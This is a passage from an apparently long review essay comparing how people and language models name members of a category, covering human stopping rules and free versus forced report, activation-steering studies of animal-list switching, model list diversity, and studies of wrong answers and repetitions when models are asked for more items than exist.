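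The total number of words cannot show whether a short list comes from a small $N$ or a low $\lambda$. A person with $N = 24$ and $\lambda = 0.03$ would name about 20 animals in a minute, and so would a person with $N = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.018$. But the person with the smaller store would name 8.7 animals in the first 15 seconds, and the other would name 7.1. *Detrending Changes the Temporal Dynamics of a Semantic Fluency Task* describes two common explanations of short lists in people with cognitive impairment. One is that the network of links between words has broken down, and the other is that the network is intact but retrieval has slowed. A smaller $N$ would roughly fit a damaged network and a lower $\lambda$ would fit slower retrieval, so it is useful to record when each answer comes.

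However, $N$ is not the number of animals a person knows. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* brings together data sets in which people named about 18 to 21 animals in one minute, but about 90 in ten. A curve with $N = 30$ could never reach 90. A curve with $N = 90$ that passed through 21 at one minute would be almost straight until then, with 5.8 new animals in the first 15 seconds and 4.7 in the last 15. The saturation curve therefore describes a search of a given length, and people who search for longer find animals that a curve fitted to the first minute would not predict.

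### When people give up

Standard fluency tests have a fixed time limit, so they reveal little about how people decide to stop. Dougherty and Harbison therefore let people search for as long as they liked. People studied lists of ten words, and each list had its own cue word. When they later saw a cue, they said the words that went with it and pressed the space bar when they could think of no more.

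The more words people recalled, the longer they searched in total, but the sooner they quit after the last word. *Optional Stopping and the Termination of Memory Retrieval*, a review, gives the shorter final wait as the main finding of studies that used this method. This is surprising, because one might expect people who had just done well to keep trying longer.

*Rational Search of Associative Memory* (Davelaar, Harbison and colleagues, 2012) reviews rules that could produce this pattern. People might stop after a fixed time, when the remaining words are too weakly stored, or after a certain number of failed attempts. An earlier simulation tested several such rules in a standard computer model of memory. The only one that fitted the data was to stop once the total number of failures since the start of the search reaches a limit.

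An example shows why this rule works. Suppose two people quit after 20 failures, where a failure is any attempt that brings up nothing new. One recalls three words and has six failures before the last one, so she makes 14 more attempts before quitting. The other recalls seven words but has 15 failures before the last one, so he makes only five more. He makes more attempts in all (27 against 23) but quits sooner after his last word. With a fixed time limit, they would have searched for equally long in total. If they had quit after a fixed number of failures in a row, they would have searched for equally long after their last word.

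Davelaar and colleagues propose that people also weigh the value of another word against the effort of finding it. In a simple version, a person stops when the next word is no longer worth the time. Suppose each new animal adds 1 point, each second of searching subtracts 0.1 points, and the search follows the curve with $N = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.03$. New animals arrive at a rate of $0.9e^{-0.03t}$ per second. This rate falls to 0.1 after 73 seconds, so the person should stop then, having named 26.7 animals. If each second subtracts 0.2 points, the person should stop after 50 seconds, having named 23.3.

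An experiment tested this idea by having students recall lists of 5 to 11 words for points. In the first block, students earned 100 points for each correct word and lost 100 for each error and each second that passed. In the second block, one group earned 150 for each correct word and lost 50 for each error or second, while another group earned 50 and lost 150. The 43 students included in the analysis averaged only 0.3 intrusions per list.

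The group with the harsher terms quit sooner than before, as the researchers had predicted. The group with the easier terms should have searched longer, but did not. The researchers suggest that people adjust when they are losing points and see no reason to when they are not. The groups did not differ reliably in number of words, so much of the extra searching under the easier terms may have been fruitless.

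The scores also show that the students did not simply maximise points. Under the harsher terms, they lost more points than they gained on any correct word that took over a third of a second to find and say. This group would have done best by pressing the space bar at once and scoring close to zero, but they averaged −161. People who agree to take a memory test probably feel that they ought to try, even when trying loses points.

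Errors could also affect when people stop. In *Recall termination in free recall*, Miller, Weidemann and Kahana (2012) asked whether people are more likely to stop after an error than after a correct word. They reanalysed 14 experiments with 1,079 participants and 28,015 attempts at recalling a list. Because recall time was fixed, they had to infer when people had given up. They counted a word as the last one if the silence after it lasted at least 12 seconds and was longer than any earlier gap between words. About two-thirds of the attempts met this test. Errors tend to come late in recall, when people are about to stop anyway, so the researchers compared errors only with correct words at the same position in the output.

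People were most likely to stop after saying a word from an earlier list, less likely after a word that wasn't on any list, and least likely after a correct word. Later in the output, they were about as likely to stop after repeating themselves as after saying a word from an earlier list. A new experiment with 80 people gave the same order, but the difference between correct words and words that weren't on any list was less reliable there. Words that weren't on any list are probably the nearest equivalent of "carrot" in an animal list.

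Miller and colleagues explain this by what each word brings to mind next. A correct word is a good cue for others from the same list, but a word from an earlier list cues more words from that earlier list. In externalized recall, when people say two words in a row from the same earlier list, the words often come from neighbouring positions on it. A repeated word tends to bring up words the person has already said. The researchers add that some other process could cause both the error and the stop. For example, a person who is running out of words might say a doubtful one and then give up.

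These results about stopping may not carry over to category naming. The lists people studied were short and had a definite end, whereas a category like animals is too large to list in full. A wrong word in a fluency test can also be a useful cue, since someone naming animals who says "carrot" may go on to "rabbit". Failed attempts probably matter in both tasks, but the number people make before stopping may differ, and errors may have a different effect.

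### Free and forced report

Editing matters only if people are allowed to withhold answers. The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith built an account of memory on this point in the 1990s. In free report, people may withhold answers, while in forced report they must give a set number even if they have to guess. Koriat and Goldsmith divide the check on an answer into monitoring and control. Monitoring is the person's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Control is the decision to give the answer if that estimate is above a threshold and withhold it otherwise. The threshold can change with the rewards for being right and the penalties for being wrong, even if the person's memory stays the same.

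On this account, a test can measure memory in two ways. Quantity is the share of all questions that a person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are correct. Suppose a person must answer all ten questions on a test and gets six right. Quantity and accuracy are then both 60 per cent. If the person is instead allowed to withhold answers and leaves out the four least certain, three of which are wrong, five of the remaining six are right. Accuracy rises to 83 per cent and quantity falls to 50 per cent, although the person remembers as much as before.

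Accuracy can also stay high when people remember less. In *The effects of delay on objective memory and on the subjective* (Raz Groman and Sadeh, 2025), people recalled an average of 8.5 words after a short delay and 5.0 after 24 hours. The share of correct words fell only from 94 to 88 per cent, and the number of intrusions did not rise reliably. After a day, people mostly gave shorter lists rather than filling the gaps with wrong words. They may have withheld more doubtful words, or fewer words of any kind may have come to mind. An externalized test could help distinguish these explanations.

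Forced report can also cause later errors, because people may remember their own wrong guesses. Laming (2022) found this in *The repetition of errors in recall* by reanalysing older experiments. In one of them, people saw pictures of objects, such as a yellow cup on the bottom shelf of a shop window. They later saw one detail, such as the colour, and had to supply the object, its location and its place in the series, guessing if they could not remember. Most guesses repeated an earlier answer at least in part, and that answer had often been wrong. Independent guesses would rarely have matched an earlier answer, because the three guesses could combine in 729 ways.

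An ordinary fluency test uses free report, because the person can stop at any time. "Name 20 breeds of sheep" becomes forced report if the examiner insists on 20. Someone who knows eight breeds has to produce 12 more, so the number of wrong items depends as much on the instruction as on the person's memory. A chatbot given the same request is in a similar position, although it may end its list for different reasons.

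### How sure should a person be before answering?

The best threshold depends on the price of an error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $c$ points and silence earns 0. If the person's chance of being right is $p$, the average score from answering is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1 - p)\,c$$

Answering is better than silence when this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives $p(1 + c) > c$, so the person should answer if

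$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If there is no penalty for errors ($c = 0$), the threshold is 0 and the person should give any answer that has some chance of being right. If the penalty is 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. Someone who is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while someone who is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6.

The points in the students' recall experiment created the same trade-off. Under the harsher terms, a correct word earned 50 points and an error lost 150, so $c = 3$ and the threshold would be 75 per cent. Under the easier terms, $c$ was one-third and the threshold would be 25 per cent. But the students also lost points for every second, and they made so few intrusions that a change in their threshold would have been hard to detect. The experiment shows that payoffs affect when people stop, but it provides little evidence about how sure they want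 to be of each word.

Most fluency tests score a wrong answer as 0, the same as silence, so someone asked to name animals loses no points by saying anything that might be one. Yet healthy people make almost no intrusions, presumably because they have their own reasons to avoid wrong answers. Saying "carrot" to an examiner is embarrassing and takes up time that could go to finding a real animal. Two people with the same knowledge could therefore make different numbers of intrusions because one minds being wrong more than the other.

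The rule also works only if confidence matches the actual chance of being right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, and a person feels 80 per cent sure of a set of answers but only half are correct. Under the rule, the person should give them all, which would lose an average of one point per answer. Raising the threshold would help only if the person felt less sure of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Screening out errors this way was harder for the older adults in Wahlheim's experiment, because their confidence distinguished right from wrong words less well.

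## Do language models search a category the way people do?

A person with one minute to name animals does better to leave a group once its members become hard to find. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, asked whether people search memory the way animals search for food in scattered patches. In the standard theory of foraging, an animal leaves a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average it could expect elsewhere, including travel time. Suppose someone has averaged one animal name every three seconds, including pauses. Farm animals come to mind every second at first, but once the next one takes more than three seconds, the person should switch to another group, such as sea creatures. People pause longer before switching groups than between names within a group, as the theory predicts.

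Language models, like people, list animals in runs of related ones. In an early attempt, Heineman, Koenen and Varma (2024), in *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency*, found that a language model generating category lists needed an extra cue to switch from one group to another. In more recent experiments, models switch without one, and researchers have begun to look for the cause inside the models.

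### What happens inside a model before it switches

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026), which tested five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The prompt asked for as many different animals as possible, separated by commas. Each model wrote 100 lists, sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and cut off at 200 tokens. The researchers used an extended version of Troyer's animal groups and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no group with the one before it. Average list length ranged from 36 animals for Gemma-2-9B to 65 for Llama-3.1-8B, with the animals in clusters of two or three.

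They first looked at the probability each model gave to the animal it was about to name. In all five models, this probability was lower when the model switched to a new cluster than when it stayed within one. The researchers compare this to the pause people make when they switch, since in both cases the next item is less certain.

They then looked at earlier stages of the calculation. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which changes a long row of numbers called activations. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the activations at a given layer are pushing the model towards. It can detect concepts that never appear in the output. For example, when a model is about to answer "Mars" to a question about the fourth planet from the sun, the lens may show "red" as highly active. The researchers had a lens for four of the five models.

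The supply at each point in a list is the number of unsaid members of the current group among the 25 most active words. If a model is naming sea animals, has already said "shark", and the only sea animals among the 25 most active words are "shark", "whale" and "squid", the supply is two. Models were more likely to switch groups as the supply fell. In the middle layers, the correlation between supply and switching was between −0.33 and −0.41 in the four models.

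This could be a side effect of counting, because the more sea animals a list contains, the fewer remain to be named, whatever the model is doing internally. The researchers tested whether the supply among the 25 active words predicted switching better than the number of animals left in the whole group. It did across most of the layers in Gemma-2-9B, but only in the last fifth of the layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the activations are already close to the model's output, and in none of the layers in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that a patch runs out inside the model is therefore good for Gemma-2-9B and weak for the other three.

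The lens also picked up words for whole groups, such as "water" or "Africa". These became more active as a model approached a switch into the matching group and peaked at the switch. Words for other groups also became more active, but less so, and then dropped sharply at the switch. The researchers suggest that the groups compete and that the model switches to the most active one.

### Steering a model towards a switch

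A correlation does not show that an internal signal has any effect, so the researchers also changed the activations while the models were writing. When a model was in the middle of a cluster, they added a pattern of numbers that represented a different group and checked whether the next animal came from that group.

The researchers built the pattern in two ways. The first averaged the patterns for individual members of the group, and it switched Gemma-2-9B to the intended group 68 per cent of the time. That result came from layer 40 of 42, where adding the pattern for "shark" and "whale" is similar to raising the final scores of those words. The second used only a word for the group, such as "water", and worked up to 45 per cent of the time, at layer 32. The second result is more informative because the model named an animal that the researchers had not used to build the pattern.

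In the last experiment, the researchers looked for a signal of switching that was common to all groups. They trained a simple classifier on the activations just before each new animal and tested it on groups it had not seen in training. The best version for Gemma-2-9B ranked a switch above a non-switch 72 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Adding the signal to the activations raised the model's switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. The researchers used random changes of the same size as a control. Steering worked less well in some models, and it was hard to make Llama-3.1-8B switch less often.

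Steering the model against switching groups seems to have made it perseverate, a side effect that the paper does not discuss, although the evidence is only one printed list. That list, apparently produced under this steering, mostly names farm animals and includes cow and goat four times each. Of the 21 animals printed, 11 are repeats, while the ordinary list beside it has none.

### Models switch less than people

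In *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) compared lists from people and models. The people had three minutes to name animals. Four Llama-3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each continued from the first animal in a human list. Models and people tended to move between the same groups of animals, and their average patterns of movement had a correlation of 0.70. However, the models stayed in each group longer. They switched groups in 40 per cent of their moves, compared with 55 per cent for people.

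*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, published July 2026) measured the same tendency without sorting animals into groups. The study compared 82 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used a program that turns text into a point in a space where related meanings lie close together, so that "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "shark". They measured how far each new animal moved the list as a whole. People took larger steps than any of the three models, although the researchers had expected the opposite. People's step sizes were also less predictable, and their animals lay further from the centre of the list.

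They also tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1, and none made a model match people on all three measures. GPT-4o's steps were indistinguishable in size from people's at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but smaller at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 and 0.9. Temperature is unlikely to have such an irregular effect, so some of these matches are probably chance.

### How varied are the answers?

The lists from one model also resemble each other more than lists from different people do. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, took lists of words beginning with F from 106 people and had 34 models imitate each person. Some models ran with different amounts of reasoning before answering, so there were 45 configurations. The prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words. In the 21 configurations that stayed close to that number, each set of lists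 had about 1,790 words in total, so the number of different words is easy to compare.

| Who produced the 106 lists | Different words | Words found in only one list |
|---|---|---|
| People | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, reasoning | 62 | 8 |

The people used more than twice as many different words as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model. Newer models were not more varied, and Anthropic's later Sonnet models were less so. The models also relied more heavily on a few favourites. If $r$ is a word's rank by popularity, the number of lists that contain it falls roughly as

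$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall. It was 0.89 for people and between 1.19 and 1.53 for the 11 most varied configurations. On these curves, the tenth most popular word would appear about 13 per cent as often as the first in people's lists, but only 3 to 6 per cent as often in the models'.

Comparing one model with 106 people may seem unfair because each person has their own vocabulary, whereas 106 lists from one model are closer to 106 tests of the same person. Qiu and colleagues therefore made mixed groups, choosing a model at random to stand in for each person. Across 1,000 such groups, the average was only 179 different words, and no group exceeded 214. The models mostly share a vocabulary. On average, 74 per cent of the words used by the less varied model in a pair also appeared in the other's lists.

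Changing the prompt can make answers somewhat more varied. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked several models questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and found that putting unrelated words or sentences before the question made the answers more diverse.

The prompt in the letter-F study gave the model the number of words listed by the person it was imitating, so the study cannot show where a model would stop without that number. In pilot tests that left the number out, the models produced far too many words. Some did so even when the number was included, and GPT-4 Turbo gave on average 57 more words than the person.

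### Networks of related words

Some researchers turn a set of lists into a network, with a point for each word and a link between words that tend to occur together. They describe the network's shape with three measures. Average path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two words, averaged over all pairs. The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a word are linked to each other. Modularity measures how cleanly the network divides into groups.

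In 2025 Wang, Deng and colleagues had models name animals while playing people in 30 occupations. According to the summary in *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?* (Cınar, Robinson and Gedik, 2026), the models' networks had longer paths, less clustering and higher modularity than the human network. If so, the models keep groups of animals further apart than people do, which would fit their lower switch rate.

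Cınar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with GPT-5 and two groups of Turkish adults, 20 who could read and 24 who were attending a literacy course, but their figures only partly support it. For animals, GPT-5's network was more modular than the literate adults' (0.53 against 0.41), which clearly fits the conclusion, but its average path was about the same length (4.05 links against 4.07). GPT-5's paths were longer for fruits and household objects. The researchers also had no network measures for individual people, so they simulated them from group averages, and their two statistical analyses gave conflicting results on whether GPT-5's paths were reliably longer than those of literate adults.

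The difference in path length may also reflect network size, since GPT-5 named many more items than the people did and larger networks tend to have longer paths. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in their letter-F study by building both networks from the same 197 words. They found longer paths in people (5.32 links) than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.40). Clustering was still higher in people. The reversal in path length could come from matching the sizes, from using a letter instead of a category, or from a different way of drawing links. Until someone tests these explanations separately, the claim that models have longer paths between words is uncertain.

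### Does similar behaviour mean a similar search?

Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the likeness between people and models is superficial. One reason to suspect it is superficial is that people write about farm animals together and sea animals together, so a program that learns to continue their writing will learn to group animals too. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) made a similar argument about an older model, GPT-J, and concluded that its human-like memory effects came from the statistics of its training text, not from its architecture.

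Models contain detailed information about how people group things. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* used a language model's attention, which measures how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, to divide people's lists into groups. People had slowed down at the boundaries between these groups, although the model had no timing data.

The steering experiments show that internal signals for groups and for switching between them affect what a model writes, which makes it less plausible that the likeness to human search is only superficial. But a model that had only learned to imitate human lists would also need some internal signal for when to switch groups. A stronger test would be to train a model on text that lists animals in random order and see whether it still listed them one group at a time.

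The foraging theory also explains switching by the time it takes to find the next item. A person stops listing farm animals because the next one is slow to come. A model does about the same amount of calculation for each token, whether the next animal is obvious or rare, so it doesn't face this delay. It switches when other animals become more probable, which need not happen for the same reason that people switch.

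Cınar and colleagues did set a time limit. They had GPT-5 answer aloud in voice mode and counted the answers it gave within 60 seconds. It averaged 60 animals, compared with 25 for the literate adults and 13.8 for those learning to read. At one animal per second, it was probably limited more by the speed of speech than by the search. Yet GPT-5 sometimes stopped before the minute was up, and the researchers then prompted it to continue, up to twice. It is very unlikely to have run out of animals, so its early stops are weak evidence of how many it could name.

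Another difference is that a person has to remember having said "cow", whereas a model's input includes its whole list so far. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the repetitions in the steered list, which show that a model can repeat a word even when the word is still in its input.

Finally, the task is easy for a model. People can name about 90 animals in ten minutes, and even a small language model's training text includes far more. The lists in these experiments mostly stop at a few dozen, long before the model would run out of animals to name. They can show how a model moves from one animal to the next when many remain, but the search could look quite different when few are left.

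### Did anyone count the intrusions?

None of these researchers reported how many intrusions their models made. Most wanted clean lists to study how the models moved from word to word, so they removed the errors or left them out of the analysis.

| Study | Task for the models | What set the length | Treatment of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leckie and colleagues | animals | the model, up to 200 tokens | left names outside the animal groups out of the switch count |
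| Lacosse and colleagues | animals | cut to 35 items | discarded any list with an invalid name |
| Qiu and colleagues | letter F | a number in the prompt | removed errors, gave no counts |
| Cınar and colleagues | animals, fruits, household objects | 60 seconds of speech | removed repeats, gave no error rates |
| Paris-Colombo and colleagues | animals | lengths drawn from human lists | merged repeats for one measure, had no measure of intrusions |

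Qiu and colleagues report that errors were rare and that repetitions were the most common kind. In the study by Leckie and colleagues, 2.4 per cent of the names fell outside the researchers' animal groups, ranging from none for Gemma-2-9B to 5.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of these names may have been intrusions, but the count would also include any real animals missing from the groups.

Lacosse and colleagues discarded any list with at least one name that was missing from a standard list of animals, and the share discarded is the nearest thing to an error rate. They discarded 18 per cent of the models' lists (511 of 2,796) and 3 per cent of the people's (18 of 699). The share discarded did not fall steadily as the models got larger. It was 13 per cent for both the 1-billion and 70-billion models, but 28 per cent for the 3-billion model. If the errors were spread evenly over lists of 35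 animals, 18 per cent would mean roughly one failed name in 170. A failed name might be a misplaced item like "carrot", an invented one like "fenhare", or a real species too obscure for the standard list.

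## What does a language model do when it runs out of known items?

In the experiments on animal lists, the models stopped long before they could have run out of animals. Smaller categories show what happens when a model does run out. The Olympic rings have five colours, so a model asked to name 25 must repeat colours, add ones that do not belong, or end the list early.

### Twenty-five colours in the Olympic rings

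In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked language models for more right answers than exist. They wrote 95 common-knowledge questions, each with a complete set of at most 15 right answers (an appendix puts the limit at 10). Each prompt looked like the start of a numbered list. For example, one stated that the following 25 colours are in the Olympic rings, then ended with the number 1 for the model to continue from. This is forced report, like demanding 20 breeds of sheep from someone who knows eight, but the prompt also falsely states that the rings have 25 colours. A person who believed it would keep looking for the other 20.

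The models came from four openly available families: Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All are old by now, and most are small. Pythia allows the cleanest comparison because its eight models learned from the same text in the same way and differ mainly in size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In most of the experiments, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each model gave one fixed list per question.

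A program then sorted the answers. It marked the first appearance of an item as either correct or a "hallucination", and every later appearance as a repetition. The researchers checked samples by hand and found the program right in more than 95 per cent of cases. One of the printed lists, of 25 planets in our solar system, went like this:

| Positions | Answers | Class in the paper |
|---|---|---|
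| 1–8 | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune | correct |
| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | hallucination |
| 14–25 | Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, several times each | repetition |

All five "hallucinations" are real bodies that orbit the sun, and astronomers once called each of them a planet. Because the paper counts misplaced items like these together with invented ones, "wrong answers" is a safer name for the class, and the paper's figures do not show how often the models invented things.

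### Right, then wrong, then repeated

Pythia-12B, the largest model in its family, almost always gave correct answers first, then new wrong ones, then repetitions, as in the planet list. Ivgi and colleagues found the same order in the other models, on a second set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and with random sampling.

Part of this order is unavoidable, because an item cannot be a repetition until the model has named it once. Correct answers tend to come early because greedy decoding starts with the most probable items, which are usually right for common knowledge. In the middle stage, the model could have gone straight from Neptune back to Mercury, but it named five new bodies first.

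The order also has exceptions. Another printed list, meant to name halogens (the group of chemical elements that includes chlorine), starts with two wrong answers, caesium and neon. Three right ones follow (fluorine, bromine and iodine), then two more wrong ones, sulphur and phosphorus, and then chlorine.

To test whether the order could be due to chance, the researchers labelled each answer 3 if it was correct, 2 if it was wrong and 1 if it was a repetition. For a list with labels $f_1, \ldots, f_n$, they defined

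$$\text{ShiftScore} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{i+1} \ge f_i\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the label rises or stays the same. But in the order that the paper reports, the labels fall from 3 to 2 to 1. As printed, the formula gives its highest score to a list in the reverse order, with repetitions first and correct answers last. The inequality should probably be $\le$. The table applies both versions to the planet list, which has 24 neighbouring pairs.

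| Order of the 25 labels | As printed (≥) | With the sign reversed (≤) |
|---|---|---|
| as the model gave them | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| back to front | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| shuffled, on average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The researchers compared each model's scores with the scores of the same answers in shuffled order, and every comparison gave a p-value below $10^{-8}$. The model's order scores better than a shuffled one under either version of the formula, because answers of the same class come in runs. If the researchers' program used the formula as printed, the test shows these runs but not which class comes first. They also note that their test statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, was always positive, but it cannot be negative. The evidence for which class comes first is in the paper's charts of individual lists, which colour every answer by its class.

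### Larger models repeat less and make more new errors

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers than smaller ones, repeated themselves less, and gave more new wrong answers. Repetition also fell and new wrong answers also rose on questions that had no correct answers. Ivgi and colleagues wrote these by taking questions about real subjects, replacing the names with made-up ones, and checking that nobody by those names existed. One prompt asked for 25 manga drawn by "Haru Tanemura", and none of the models replied that it did not know the artist. New wrong answers made up about 15 per cent of the answers from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30 per cent from the larger ones.

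Some of the titles may be real manga by other people rather than inventions. The larger models were more likely to give a new title and less likely to repeat one. A likely reason is that a small model has little to draw on except the items already in its list, while a larger one has learned enough about manga titles to produce another that fits. More training had a similar effect. A copy of Pythia-6.9B saved after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training mostly repeated itself, while later copies gave more correct answers and more new wrong ones.

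In fluency-test terms, the stronger models made fewer perseverations and more intrusions. This makes their errors harder to catch, because a reader can spot the fourth "Vesta" without knowing any astronomy but has to look up an unfamiliar manga.

Biographies showed a similar pattern. Larger Pythia models wrote more statements about little-known people than smaller ones did, and more false ones. Llama 3 8B's biography of an actress began with mostly true statements, then included more false ones, such as details about her parents, then reworded earlier text, and finally repeated whole passages. The researchers measured this drift by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies usually scored 0.7 to 0.8, while those by the weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Counting only exact repetitions would miss the rewording that comes before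 them.

Like greater size, instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a base model into a chatbot) mostly made models repeat themselves less and give more wrong answers. The exception was Llama 3 70B, which gave fewer answers of every kind after tuning, often because it ended the list early or changed the subject. The share of its answers that were wrong stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is surprising because errors are concentrated late in a list, so stopping at the right point should remove mostly errors. The model may have cut short some lists that it could have continued correctly, or skipped some lists altogether.

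### Changing the request

The demand for 25 answers could have caused these results, so Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt, which then said only that the following colours are in the Olympic rings. Wrong answers still increased with the size of the Pythia models, from 2.9 to 6.2, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 (apparently averages per list). The researchers conclude that models "volunteer" wrong answers even when nobody asks for extra ones.

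That conclusion is too strong for base models like these. Their developers trained them on fixed-length stretches of text, so they rarely produce the end-of-sequence token and keep writing until the program cuts them off. To stop listing colours, the model has to begin something else, such as a new list. A person who was not allowed to stop would also make more intrusions.

The researchers sampled five answers to each question from Pythia-12B at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less but gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. For example, if the model gives a correct item a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks that item, but sampling at a temperature of 1 picks something less probable in almost half of the runs.

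Finally, the researchers told the instruction-tuned models to list only "facts you are sure of" and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of them gave more wrong answers than without this instruction. The researchers suggest that the models were, in effect, sure of their wrong answers. The models may also have responded to the instruction to "complete" the list, which was in the same sentence of the prompt.

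Base models are poor at following instructions, so the researchers instead put three example lists before each question. One was introduced as a list of 25 moons of Mars but contained only Phobos and Deimos before the text moved on to another topic. With these examples, Pythia and OLMo models stopped only slightly more often and still gave more than seven wrong answers per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 models stopped much more often, in some cases leaving up to 20 of the 25 places empty on average. The share of wrong answers among those they gave still rose with model size.

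Pythia-410M also seemed to have learned to stop. The researchers read its output and found that it usually wrote five items, often with repetitions, and then produced the same short list again and again. This resembles what Sandson and Albert call stuck-in-set perseveration, because the model carried the form of the examples over to a question where it did not fit.

Ivgi and colleagues call these errors "unavoidable" in current models when knowledge is lacking. The Llama results are evidence against that, since three examples of lists that end early were enough to make some models end theirs. The study supports the narrower conclusion that most models of that time filled the places they were given, and few stopped at the right point on their own.

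### Why longer answers contain more errors

A drop in accuracy towards the end of an answer could have several causes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tried to separate three of them in GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Pythia. They asked it for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. A program split each biography into single statements and checked each one against Wikipedia, then against a web search if Wikipedia did not support it. Precision, the share of statements the program could support, fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 per cent at 200 and 90.5 per cent at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent.

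The fall is steeper than it looks, because the average for a long answer includes its reliable opening. Suppose that a 500-word biography begins with material like that in the 100-word version and has the same number of statements per word. The precision of the other 400 words would then be

$$\frac{500 \times 90.5 - 100 \times 94.5}{400} = 89.5 \text{ per cent}$$

The error rate in the added material would be 10.5 per cent, almost twice the 5.5 per cent in the short version. The checking program agreed with human judges on only 89 per cent of the statements in a test. A fault in the program that affects all lengths equally would distort the measured error rates more than the trend across lengths.

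One possible cause is that errors spread. Once a model has written something false, it predicts the next statement from a text that contains the falsehood. To test this, Zhao and colleagues marked each statement in a biography as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They subtracted the biography's average error rate from each mark, which leaves a deviation $d_t$ for statement number $t$, and calculated how strongly the deviations went together at a distance of $k$ statements:

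$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \cdots + d_{N-k}\,d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \cdots + d_N^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of statements in the biography. The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring statements and close to zero for statements further apart, so one error made another slightly more likely in the next statement but had no clear effect after that.

They also changed a detail in the first sentence of a biography, such as the date of birth, and let the model continue. The change lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97 to 83 per cent, but that of the second sentence only from 92.0 to 91.5 per cent. Everything after the opening was slightly more accurate with the false opening than with the true one (91.2 against 90.8 per cent). This is good evidence that a single wrong date does little harm to the accuracy of what follows. It is weaker evidence about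 lists, because a date of birth has little bearing on the rest of a career, whereas an invented animal is an example of what the next item might look like.

The researchers also tested whether length alone makes the model less accurate, since a longer text gives it more to take into account, and found that it did not. They asked for two sections on different topics and varied only the length of the first. The second was always about 200 words on the person's career. Its precision was 92.5 per cent after a short section on early life and 92.3 per cent after one of about 400 words. When the first section was about personal life, precision in the second rose slightly as the first grew.

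That left exhaustion of facts, the idea that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to rely on less certain material as it goes on. To test this, the researchers asked for 400 words on one topic, such as early life or career, in some prompts and 200 words on each of two topics in others. They pooled the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics with the same number of words.

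| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

The gap was in the same direction for every pair of topics and ranged from 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A model allowed to change the topic can use the best-known facts about both topics, while one that must stay on a person's childhood soon has only obscure details left. The gap is not large, but the original drop was only four points.

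The evidence for exhaustion is fairly strong for biographies by GPT-4o. One direct comparison supports it and two tests ruled out rival explanations, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the model's knowledge running out. Exhaustion also fits the planet list, where correct answers ended exactly when there were no more planets. Someone naming animals can delay running out by switching from farm animals to fish, but a small category has no other group to switch to.

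### Do errors come in streaks?

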